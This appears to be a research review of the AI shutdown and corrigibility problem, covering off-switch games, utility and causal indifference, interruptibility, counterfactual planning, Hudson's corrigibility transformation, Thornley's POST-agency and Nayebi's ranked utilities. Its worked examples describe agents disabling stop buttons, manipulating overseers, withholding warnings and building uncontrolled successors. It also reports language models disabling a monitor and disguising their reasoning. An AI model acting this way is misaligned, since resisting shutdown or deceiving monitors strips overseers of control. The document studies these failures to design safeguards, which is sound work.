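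Even an agent that has learned people's values perfectly may have another reason to accept oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human may know a crucial fact about the world that the agent doesn't, and so may see that the agent's plan would be disastrous. The agent could also be unsure of its own competence. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent treats both its goal and its competence as settled, it gains from making people less likely to override it, even when its goal is human welfare.

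Clark argues that the people who can override the agent are usually a tiny fraction of those whose welfare it counts. If a thousand overseers act for eight billion people, manipulating all of them affects only one person in eight million, so even a large harm to each barely changes total welfare. The argument depends on the harm being confined to the overseers and on the agent seeing no value in being corrected. An agent that expects correction to be useful has a reason to keep its overseers independent, and that reason doesn't shrink as the population grows. Clark notes that people disagree about how common settled goals are in practice, and that nobody has tested whether systems treat their own competence as settled.

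### When each side knows something the other does not

Differences in knowledge can also give an agent a reason not to wait. The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is rational and that both sides want the same thing.

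In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She therefore stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The expected value of always waiting is 1.

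They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code either gains 3 or loses 1, for an average gain of 1. When the assistant waits, she knows that the code is modern, so she can stop the assistant on version 1.0 and let it proceed on version 2.0. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant bypasses her half the time, although it has the right goal and she makes no mistakes.

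If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could stop both bad combinations, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her all of it, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant always waits. But by the same reasoning, if she can tell the assistant everything she knows, it never needs to wait for her.

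Giving the human only some of the information she lacks can reduce her control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only whether she has version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always waits. If she can also distinguish version 1.0 from version 1.1, the assistant stops consulting her about one of the two kinds of code, so she has less control even though the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra detail lets the human and the assistant run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the assistant's waiting signals which kind of code it has.

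Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to the set the assistant can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. These results show that such cases exist but don't establish how common they are. They also assume one round of play and no penalty for using the human's attention. But they matter most for the systems that people most want to be able to switch off, which may know a great deal that their overseers don't and be unable to explain it all.

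Several proposals from 2025 therefore combine uncertainty with other requirements, or do without it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which each message from the human includes a shutdown instruction. It also calls for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, and for utilities where no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and that nobody knows how to build such an agent. It proposes a modification that works with any goal.

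In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the agent a small set of separate utilities, ranked so that a higher one always takes priority. This guarantees corrigibility in a modified version of Garber and colleagues' game without requiring the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't rely on inferring preferences. It addresses when an agent should call on a human whose capacity for oversight is limited, a limit that the off-switch game leaves out.

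## Making an agent indifferent to its stop button

An agent that lets people stop it only because it is uncertain about what they want may no longer let them once it has learned enough. Utility indifference compensates the agent for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. This method doesn't depend on what the agent knows about people.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with an example in which a guard can blow up an AI system that might turn against people. Normally the system would have a reason to seize the detonator first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. To make the system indifferent in this way, its designers add a correction to its utility function. They need access to the function but don't have to understand what it rewards.

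### Paying for the shutdown

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for its work, or 0 if someone presses its stop button, which happens with probability 0.5. The agent can disable the button, but it loses 1 point for doing so.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 10 points on shutdown | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

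Without compensation the agent disables the button, and with it the agent leaves the button alone.

The compensation for shutdown has to be the right size. If shutdown gave the agent 15 points and pressing the button took away 1, the agent would press the button itself, because it would get 14 points instead of the 12.5 it could expect from leaving the button alone. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that couldn't reach its button might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press it. A fixed amount also becomes wrong when the value of the work changes. If the work becomes worth 100 points and the compensation stays at 10, the agent gets 99 points by disabling the button and can expect only 55 by leaving it alone.

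Soares and colleagues therefore make the payment depend on what the agent has done. In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility is U_N if nobody has pressed the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody has, where U_N is its normal utility function, U_S rewards shutting down, and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

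The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is then E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, f(a₁) is fixed, and the agent can only raise its utility by maximising U_S, which means shutting down.

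Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that these expectations must be the agent's own. If the designers think the work is worth 10 and compensate the agent by that amount, but the agent thinks it is worth 30, the agent expects 29 from disabling the button and 20 from leaving it alone.

### Conditioning on the button or intervening on it

The compensated agent judges its first action by E[U_N | no press; a₁], its average normal utility in the cases where nobody presses the button. But the agent can influence which cases those are.

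Suppose the agent can choose between a safe project worth 12 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0. It can also build a device that presses the stop button whenever the risky project fails.

- Conditioning on no press: if the button stays up, the venture must have succeeded, so the venture is worth 20.
- Intervening with do(no press): the button stays up whatever happens to the venture, so the venture is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

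An agent that conditions chooses the venture, and an agent that intervenes chooses the safe project. The venture fails half the time. When it does, the device presses the button and the agent gets 20 points in compensation, while the people it works for get nothing. The agent that conditions makes the same mistake as the clinic at the start of the report by treating the cases without a press as a fair sample, although the device has removed the failures from them.

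Soares and colleagues describe the same problem with a coin toss and a small mechanical arm, and warn of worse versions. An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people will press the button for it. If people tend to stop it when things are going very well by its own standards, it has a reason to change those people. Arbital's undated reference article *Utility indifference* gives an example in which an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI system commits to pressing its button if and only if the asteroid hits, so Earth looks safe given that the button isn't pressed.

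Armstrong's 2010 version compares only worlds with the same history up to the press. Once the venture has failed, the correction should therefore give the agent only what it could still earn after a failure, which is nothing. But if the device always presses the button after a failure, no unpressed worlds share that history, and the correction divides zero by zero. Armstrong recommended tying the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant, but a button that people press for reasons can't have a constant probability of being pressed.

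Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the division by using the value of carrying on from the present situation. When the agent switches from reward function R to R′ after history h, it receives a corrective reward of

V*(R, h) − V(R′, h),

where V*(R, h) is the best total it could have expected under R, and V(R′, h) is what it now expects under R′. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. With this correction, their concert robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. The theorem covers a switch at a scheduled time. If we apply the same formula to a press after the venture fails, the compensation is zero, and the venture is again worth 10.

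### The two algorithms

*Human Control* applies utility indifference and its causal variant to the shutdown problem. The agent follows a rule π₁ before the human's request H (0 for shutdown, 1 for carrying on) and a rule π₂ after it. R^N is the normal reward, and R^S is −k if the system fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds.

Utility indifference has three steps, the last of which uses Soares and colleagues' formula:

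1. For each π₁, find the response that maximises E[H × R^N + (1 − H) × R^S].
2. Assuming that response, set f(π₁) = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0].
3. Choose the π₁ and π₂ that maximise E[H × R^N + (1 − H) × (R^S + f(π₁))].

Causal indifference takes one step. Choose the policy that maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

The agent prepares for both requests and gives them fixed weights. Nothing it does can change those weights, so it has no reason to influence the request. Carey and Everitt classify this as a path-specific objective that cuts the path from the agent's first decision to the request.

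They prove that, if k is large enough, each algorithm produces a form of shutdown instructability (the combination of obedience, vigilance and caution from the previous section), though the assumptions differ between algorithms.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Only to requests that actually occur | To any request, including one set from outside |
| Vigilance | Assumed of every policy whose first stage maximises E[R^N given H = 1] | Assumed of every policy that is optimal for the objective |
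| Caution | Assumed of every policy | Assumed of every policy that is optimal for the objective |
| Ability to stop | Every first stage the algorithm might choose must leave a way to obey | At least one policy must be obedient |
| Chance of each request | Must be above zero under every policy | No condition |

The proof that causal indifference produces obedience is short. Suppose the expected normal reward always lies between −η and η. A policy that would disobey a shutdown request with probability p scores at most η − kp, and an obedient policy scores at least −η. Any k above 2η/p therefore gives the obedient policy the higher score.

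Neither theorem shows that indifference keeps the human vigilant. Both assume it, and that assumption is the hardest one to check.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general result that explains much of what goes wrong. If an agent gets a constant payoff whenever some event happens, and can't affect the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible. Someone whose payoff is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change their payoff. Utility indifference likewise makes an agent plan as if nobody will ever press its button, so it doesn't prepare for a press.

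Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machinery respond to the stop button would lower the agent's score by 0.1 points, and machinery that keeps running after the button is pressed scores −1,000 on the shutdown utility.

| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
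| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Score under utility indifference | 9.9 | 10 |
| Score under causal indifference | 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |

The compensation formula subtracts the shutdown utility, so it fully offsets any penalty the agent would receive for ruining its own shutdown, even a penalty of a million. For the same reason, the agent won't use any resources to repair a broken button, keep the shutdown function in its own code, or ensure that its successors obey. According to Soares and colleagues, the version of indifference in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) avoids this failure, but its agents still take bad gambles because they act on incorrect beliefs.

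Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to build machinery that stops on request and to maintain whatever carries out a shutdown, because part of its score comes from a world where the shutdown request has arrived. But the intervention do(H = 0) delivers the request even if the wire from the button is broken, so the agent still has no reason to repair the wire.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to tell people what they need to know. Suppose a tank is about to leak, and the overseer would stop the work if she knew. The effort of warning her would lower the agent's score by 0.01 points. The agent gains nothing from her making a good decision, so it doesn't warn her. Carey and Everitt give an example in which both algorithms actively cause harm. Manipulating the overseer helps the agent with its task, but also sometimes keeps her from asking for shutdown when she wants it. The agent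 is indifferent to whether she asks, but it manipulates her for the sake of the task, and she ends up worse off than if it had shut down.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could also delete the corrective reward itself without gaining or losing anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the later reward, which leaves the agent with a small stake in it. In his 2010 paper, Armstrong expects a self-improving system to keep its correction unless it has a separate reason to drop it, such as a threat from someone who destroys systems that have such a correction.

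### Using rare events as interventions

Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes one way to approximate do(no press) with a real random event. With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism jams the button so it can't go down. With the same tiny probability, another mechanism presses it automatically. The agent's normal utility counts only in the first case and its shutdown utility only in the second. In both cases, pushing the button or guarding it has no effect, so the agent does neither. The agent can see whether the button has gone down but not why, so it obeys the button in ordinary cases too. Until it sees whether the button goes down, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions, because it doesn't yet know which goal it will have.

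Armstrong and O'Rourke do something similar with the concert robot. A human checks the ID of 1% of the people who arrive, and the robot's reward for serving drinks counts only those people. Handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the robot's reward, because the human corrects the mistakes in the cases that count.

Taylor identifies two problems with her scheme. One is that the agent makes bad bets, because it plans only for worlds in which the button's behaviour is unrelated to whether anyone pushes it. Suppose people push the button half the time, and someone offers the agent a ticket that pays a dollar if the button is pushed but doesn't go down. The agent would pay up to 50 cents for the ticket, even though a working button almost never fails.

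The other, more dangerous problem is that if people push the button and it jams, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent's normal utility counts only in worlds where the button can't go down, so it has a strong reason to prepare for those attempts, for instance by manipulating people into not using the bombs. Telling everyone to do nothing if the button fails would remove that reason, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. An agent that calculates with do(no press) directly has the same problem, because it also considers worlds where people are frustrated by a button that doesn't work.

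### Learning from interruptions

Many agents learn by trial and error instead of planning with an explicit model. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied whether such agents learn to avoid being stopped. According to Arbital's summary of their work, an agent is interruptible if people can interrupt it, for example by forcing it to do nothing for three rounds, without the agent learning to prevent this.

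Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on its learning rule. Suppose a robot can reach work worth 10 points through a corridor, where people stop it half the time, or by a detour that loses it 1 point.

- A Q-learning robot learns from an interruption that doing nothing in the corridor earns 0, but it still values the corridor at 10, the worth of its best action there. It takes the corridor, because 10 is more than 9.
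- A Sarsa robot averages over what it actually does there, working half the time and doing nothing half the time, so it values the corridor at 5. It takes the detour.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having the agent update its estimates after each interruption as if it had gone on to take the best action.

This protection depends on how the system records an interruption. If the log shows that the robot did nothing, Q-learning works as described. If someone cuts the power and the log shows that the robot chose to work and earned nothing, the robot's estimate of the value of working falls to 5, and it learns to take the detour as well. The analysis also assumes that the agent can't modify itself, so it doesn't address whether an agent would preserve its off switch.

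### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, changes the model the agent plans with and leaves the reward unchanged. The design uses two causal diagrams.

The learning world describes how the real system runs. It contains the environment, the agent's actions, a growing record of observations, and a mode that is either "go" or "stop". Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to "stop", in which the agent does nothing.

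The planning world is the model the agent uses to choose its actions. It contains the reward function and the agent's learned predictions about the environment, but no mode. People in this world may press the button, but the agent carries on as before.

At every step, the agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one, unless the mode is "stop". Since the agent loses nothing from a press in the planning world, it has no direct reason to prevent one. It values the venture at 10 because pressing the button after a failure doesn't change the planned result.

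In Holtman's design, the mode can also switch after a time limit, in case the people in charge become unable to act, or through a safety interlock that stops the agent if its expected score in the planning world rises above a set level. The interlock is meant for an agent whose power grows faster than people can follow.

Holtman calls the planning agent indifferent to a variable if replacing that variable's equation with any other leaves the expected utility unchanged. The test that rules out instrumental control incentives also guarantees this indifference, but here the test applies to a diagram that the designer has deliberately altered. Holtman argues that even an intelligent agent would not remove the interlocks to increase its reward, because only the planning agent has that reward function, and there are no interlocks in its world.

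This reply addresses the direct incentive to block the button but not the indirect ones. An agent rewarded for paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping it make them. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better on people who can't use the button, so it will block the button first. If the plan looks very likely to succeed, the expected score may pass the limit, and the interlock will then stop the agent before it takes the first step. A plan that looks less likely to succeed could stay below the limit.

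The planning world can also be a poor guide to the real one. The agent may have learned something false, so an action that is harmless in the planning world could damage an interlock in reality. Random exploration could also damage one. Even if the agent has learned nothing false, the planning world misrepresents the button by design. In earlier simulations of a related agent, which had a terminal for updating its reward function, the people in the planning world physically attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. The real agent then acts on plans made for that conflict, much as Taylor's agent prepares for bombs. Holtman warns that editing the planning world to make its people stronger could make such an agent more dangerous in reality.

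A related problem is that the agent may dismantle parts of its own processor if they are in its way, because in the planning world its commands take effect whatever happens to the processor that sends them. It might also melt down the terminal for scrap metal. To protect the terminal, Holtman proposes putting it far from the factory and giving the agent a nearby supply of metal that is easier to get.

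Successor agents are a problem here too. If the agent builds a helper to earn more reward in the planning world, it has no reason to give the helper interlocks. The limit on expected score applies to the combined power of both, so it may stop the main agent before the helper is finished. If the score passes the limit only after the helper has started running, the main agent stops and the helper carries on. Holtman leaves this problem unsolved and recommends several independent safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once.

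## Goals that accept changes, and preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

An agent that is indifferent to its stop button has no reason to block it, but also no reason to keep it working. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson gives the agent a small reward for accepting changes to its goal, including shutdown, without creating a reason to seek them.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

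Hudson's example is a grid where an agent earns a reward for reaching a target. On the way, it crosses a tile that usually sends a shutdown request, but it can first take a detour to press a button that turns the tile off. We want the agent to take the direct route and accept the request if it comes.

Suppose the target is worth 32 points, each step of delay reduces its value by 5%, and the tile sends a request 90% of the time, as in Hudson's experiments. Suppose also that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14.

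| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour, accept requests | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses. If we forbid it to refuse, it makes the detour, because 15.6 is more than 1.9. If we pay it enough for shutting down, it walks back and forth over the tile until a request comes. Hudson's transformation avoids both problems:

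1. With every action a, let the agent choose whether to refuse (i = 0) or accept (i = 1) any change that people request through designated channels.
2. Predict how much the action would achieve under the original goal G if the agent refused. Call this Q_G(s, a₀), where s is the current state.
3. Reward the agent at once with R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ × 1[i = 1]. The last term is a bonus of δ for choosing to accept.
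4. Make the agent maximise only this immediate reward.

The right-hand column uses a bonus of 8, which is the same on both routes and so doesn't affect which one the agent takes. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. Since the prediction assumes that refusing takes no effort, any effort spent on blocking requests only lowers the reward. Like MONA, the method rewards one step at a time, but it uses the agent's own prediction in place of an overseer's approval.

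Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive every requested change. The main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. This holds because the reward depends only on what would happen if the agent refused the change, and guaranteeing that the goal survives makes no difference to an agent that refuses.

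The theorem also shows that, up to the first request, the transformed agent does as well on the original goal as the original agent would. This part assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. That assumption could fail if people treat an agent differently once they know its goal, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more with a corrigible agent.

None of this covers channels the designers have not designated. If people would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the prediction in step 2 includes the power cut, which gives the agent a reason to guard its power supply. Jessica Taylor's agent had a similar reason to prepare for bombs. The transformation also does not discourage interference when the agent loses nothing by it, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the channels. To cover successors, Hudson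 adds a penalty for creating agents that lack the same property, but someone has to specify which actions create such agents.

### What the transformation did in experiments

Hudson trained agents in a grid with two shutdown tiles, one of them a designated channel. The agents were supposed to accept requests from the designated tile and disable the other. The designated tile sent a request 90% of the time, so an agent that always accepted would shut down in about 90% of runs.

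| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Turned off the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| 128 points for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The comparison with the second row is weaker than it looks. An agent that can get 128 points for shutting down should not refuse in order to reach a target worth 32. All the agents had first practised routes on which they refused, and the later training was apparently too short to undo that practice, even with a strong incentive.

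In another grid, agents picked fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a request to stop wanting unripe fruit. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted the new goal in 95% of trials, compared with 74% for an agent given a large reward for accepting and 5% for a standard agent. An agent that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit and also collected less of the ripe fruit, which nobody objected to.

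Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models worked on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected the intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of problems, as the experiment intended. The transformed goal explicitly included not disabling the monitor, so these reductions mostly show that the models followed an instruction. Hudson left training a language model on the transformed reward to future work.

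### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

Hudson's method changes the reward for each action, while Elliott Thornley's changes which outcomes the agent compares. A theorem about ordinary preferences motivates Thornley's method. Thorstad sets out the theorem for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. Suppose the agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 4.

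| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Press | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The agent prevents the press. If we swap the 10 and the 4, it presses the button itself. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will prevent or cause the press whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. Five are standard conditions on rational choice, such as preferring a higher chance of a better outcome and planning by working backwards from later choices. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

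Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it shows a danger of catastrophe, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to stop. An urgent request should change what the agent expects, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish preventing a button press from preventing one that people have asked for, which violates the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that designers would struggle to train a reliable aversion to interfering with buttons, or to make an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

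Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For each function that favours shutdown in a new situation, one can construct many equally likely ones that favour carrying on. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. These replies don't rule out the risk, but they show that the theorems need further premises about what agents learn. Experiments such as the tests of shutdown resistance in *ShutdownMod* (2026) can partly test those premises.

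### Comparing only runs of equal length

Thornley proposed a way around the theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* and gives the fullest account in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a complete history of what the agent does up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-day history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-day history and a three-day one.

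Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from giving both options equal utility, as utility indifference tries to do, because a small improvement to either option would then decide the choice. A POST agent keeps choosing at random between running for three days and running for ten, even if we improve what it would achieve in the ten days.

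Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real choices are between gambles, and a competent agent will assign some probability to every possible length whatever it does. It can therefore compare its options length by length. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will be neutral, meaning it never gives up anything it values merely to make some lengths more likely than others. The main condition resembles the attitude of a customer who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally and so won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.

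With a few more conditions, the agent chooses the option X with the highest

Σ_l u_l(X),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. The probability of each length doesn't appear. The table applies this rule to three of Thornley's examples, each with an early and a late shutdown.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum that the agent compares |
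|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.90 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Take a profit now | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Invest | 0.01 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Work | 0.01 | 1 | 101 | 100.0 | 102 |
| Steal | 0.99 | 2 | 102 | 3.0 | 104 |

Resisting shutdown lowers the agent's score by one point at either run length, so the agent allows shutdown, whereas an agent that maximised its expected score would resist. The agent can still invest for the future. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment, but who still makes plans. An agent with utility indifference, by contrast, plans as if shutdown will never come.

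### Unlikely futures and good news

Hudson objects that this agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. In the table, it would still invest even if its chance of running long enough to collect the 3 points were one in a million. Thornley's method lets designers give some lengths less weight than others, but those weights stay fixed when a shutdown command suddenly makes a long run much less likely.

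The last two rows of the table show a related fault. Stealing earns one point more than working for either run length, so the agent steals, although this almost guarantees an early shutdown and gives up nearly all of the expected 100 points. Thornley concedes that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to subtract points for theft, repeating this for each new fault. This works for mistakes that people notice and can survive.

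An agent can also treat a long run as evidence. Suppose that resisting and then surviving would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. The sum for resisting then rises from 2 to 10, which is more than the 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist feebly and almost certainly fail. Surviving without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue.

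The agent can also manage the news, making the same mistake as the indifferent agent that built a device to press its button after a failure. Suppose it will soon get good or bad news with equal probability. After bad news, it runs for a long time and scores 2. After good news, it scores 5 if it runs for a long time, but people usually stop it early. It could now build a robot that resists shutdown after good news.

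| | Bad news, long run (score 2) | Good news, early stop (score 2) | Good news, long run (score 5) | Average score in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

The robot raises the average by changing which cases are long runs, so the agent builds it unless that takes too many resources. Thornley points out that the agent has to commit itself in advance, because it no longer gains by resisting once the news has arrived. Such commitments take resources, and Thornley expects agents to make them in ways that use few resources and that people would notice. This makes the problem rarer, but an agent that routinely writes and launches other programs may need few resources to commit itself.

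### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents. An agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length of run, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. If the agent has chosen the short run three times in a row, the multiplier in round four is 0.85 for another short run and 1.17 for a long one. The agent would gain by alternating, but it can't remember what it did, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses all lengths equally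 often and collects as much as possible within each.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the test from a single grid to many. It measures usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collects, given how long it chose to run. In unfamiliar grids, agents with the new reward scored 11% to 18% higher on this measure than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

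An updated account of the project, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about work tasks. After training, both chose the longer run about half the time, down from 99.5% for Qwen and 79% for Llama. When two options had the same length, they almost never picked the worse one.

The harder test used gambles, which had not appeared in training. In one question, a model is drafting a speech that will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown from 40% to 70%, but the effort lowers both scores by one. This increases the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximises expected score should make the effort and a neutral model should not.

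| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of questions where influencing was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The researchers note that the training did more than make the models' answers random, because random answers would have moved the probabilities towards 50%. But by Thornley's definition, a neutral agent never accepts a loss to influence its shutdown, so a model that does so 23% or 30% of the time still lacks the preference that the theory requires. The models also picked from a list in the test, so the results don't show what they would do as agents that could actually delay shutdown.

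### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that an agent made safe in this way gives up a lot of value. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button for more time and collect one worth 4. A neutral agent chooses between these with equal probability and averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin is worth 400, the averages are 201 and 400. Both agents get the top score for usefulness, because that measure only compares runs of the same length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes.

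Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid it because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it, and agents with that preference may resist shutdown. Thornley's theory also implies that the coin toss happens in training, where the agent knows exactly how long each run will be. A deployed agent would be uncertain about the length and could choose investments reliably.

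This answers the coin example but not the tax example. The choice between working and stealing involves uncertain run lengths, and the neutral agent still gives up an expected 97 points. Thornley argues that the agent's reasoning is not a mistake, because unlike the tax dodger it has no preference for the outcome it makes less likely. But its user does have that preference and bears the loss. Retraining can stop the agent from stealing, but it can't make the agent value staying in operation without undoing the design. Whether the design is worth this loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, which Thorstad also disputes.

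### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi keeps the agent's interest in its task but ranks other aims above it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts by proving that no single reward function whose discounted total the agent maximises can meet all five corrigibility criteria across a certain class of environments. The criteria require the agent to shut down when asked, not prevent a shutdown request, not cause one, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. In these environments, shutting down earns zero reward from then on, the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward, and some catastrophic states earn positive reward.

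The theorem applies only to rewards that favour catastrophe and tampering over shutdown, so it doesn't rule out a single reward function without these faults. It is also compatible with Hudson's theorem, because Hudson's agent maximises only its immediate reward.

Nayebi's alternative adds up five separate utilities, with weights that let the higher ones dominate:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting or switching off without it.
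2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells her is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the agent's beliefs.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. If the agent acts without waiting, it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points on deference. It can gain at most 84 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 20 for the task, a total of 145, so it waits however valuable the task looks.

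In a one-round adaptation of Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy is to always wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth, even if the human makes mistakes. Always waiting can lead to worse results, as it did for the file-deleting assistant that couldn't tell its user which code it had. Nayebi's assistant may avoid this problem by sending messages, if they can convey what the human needs to know.

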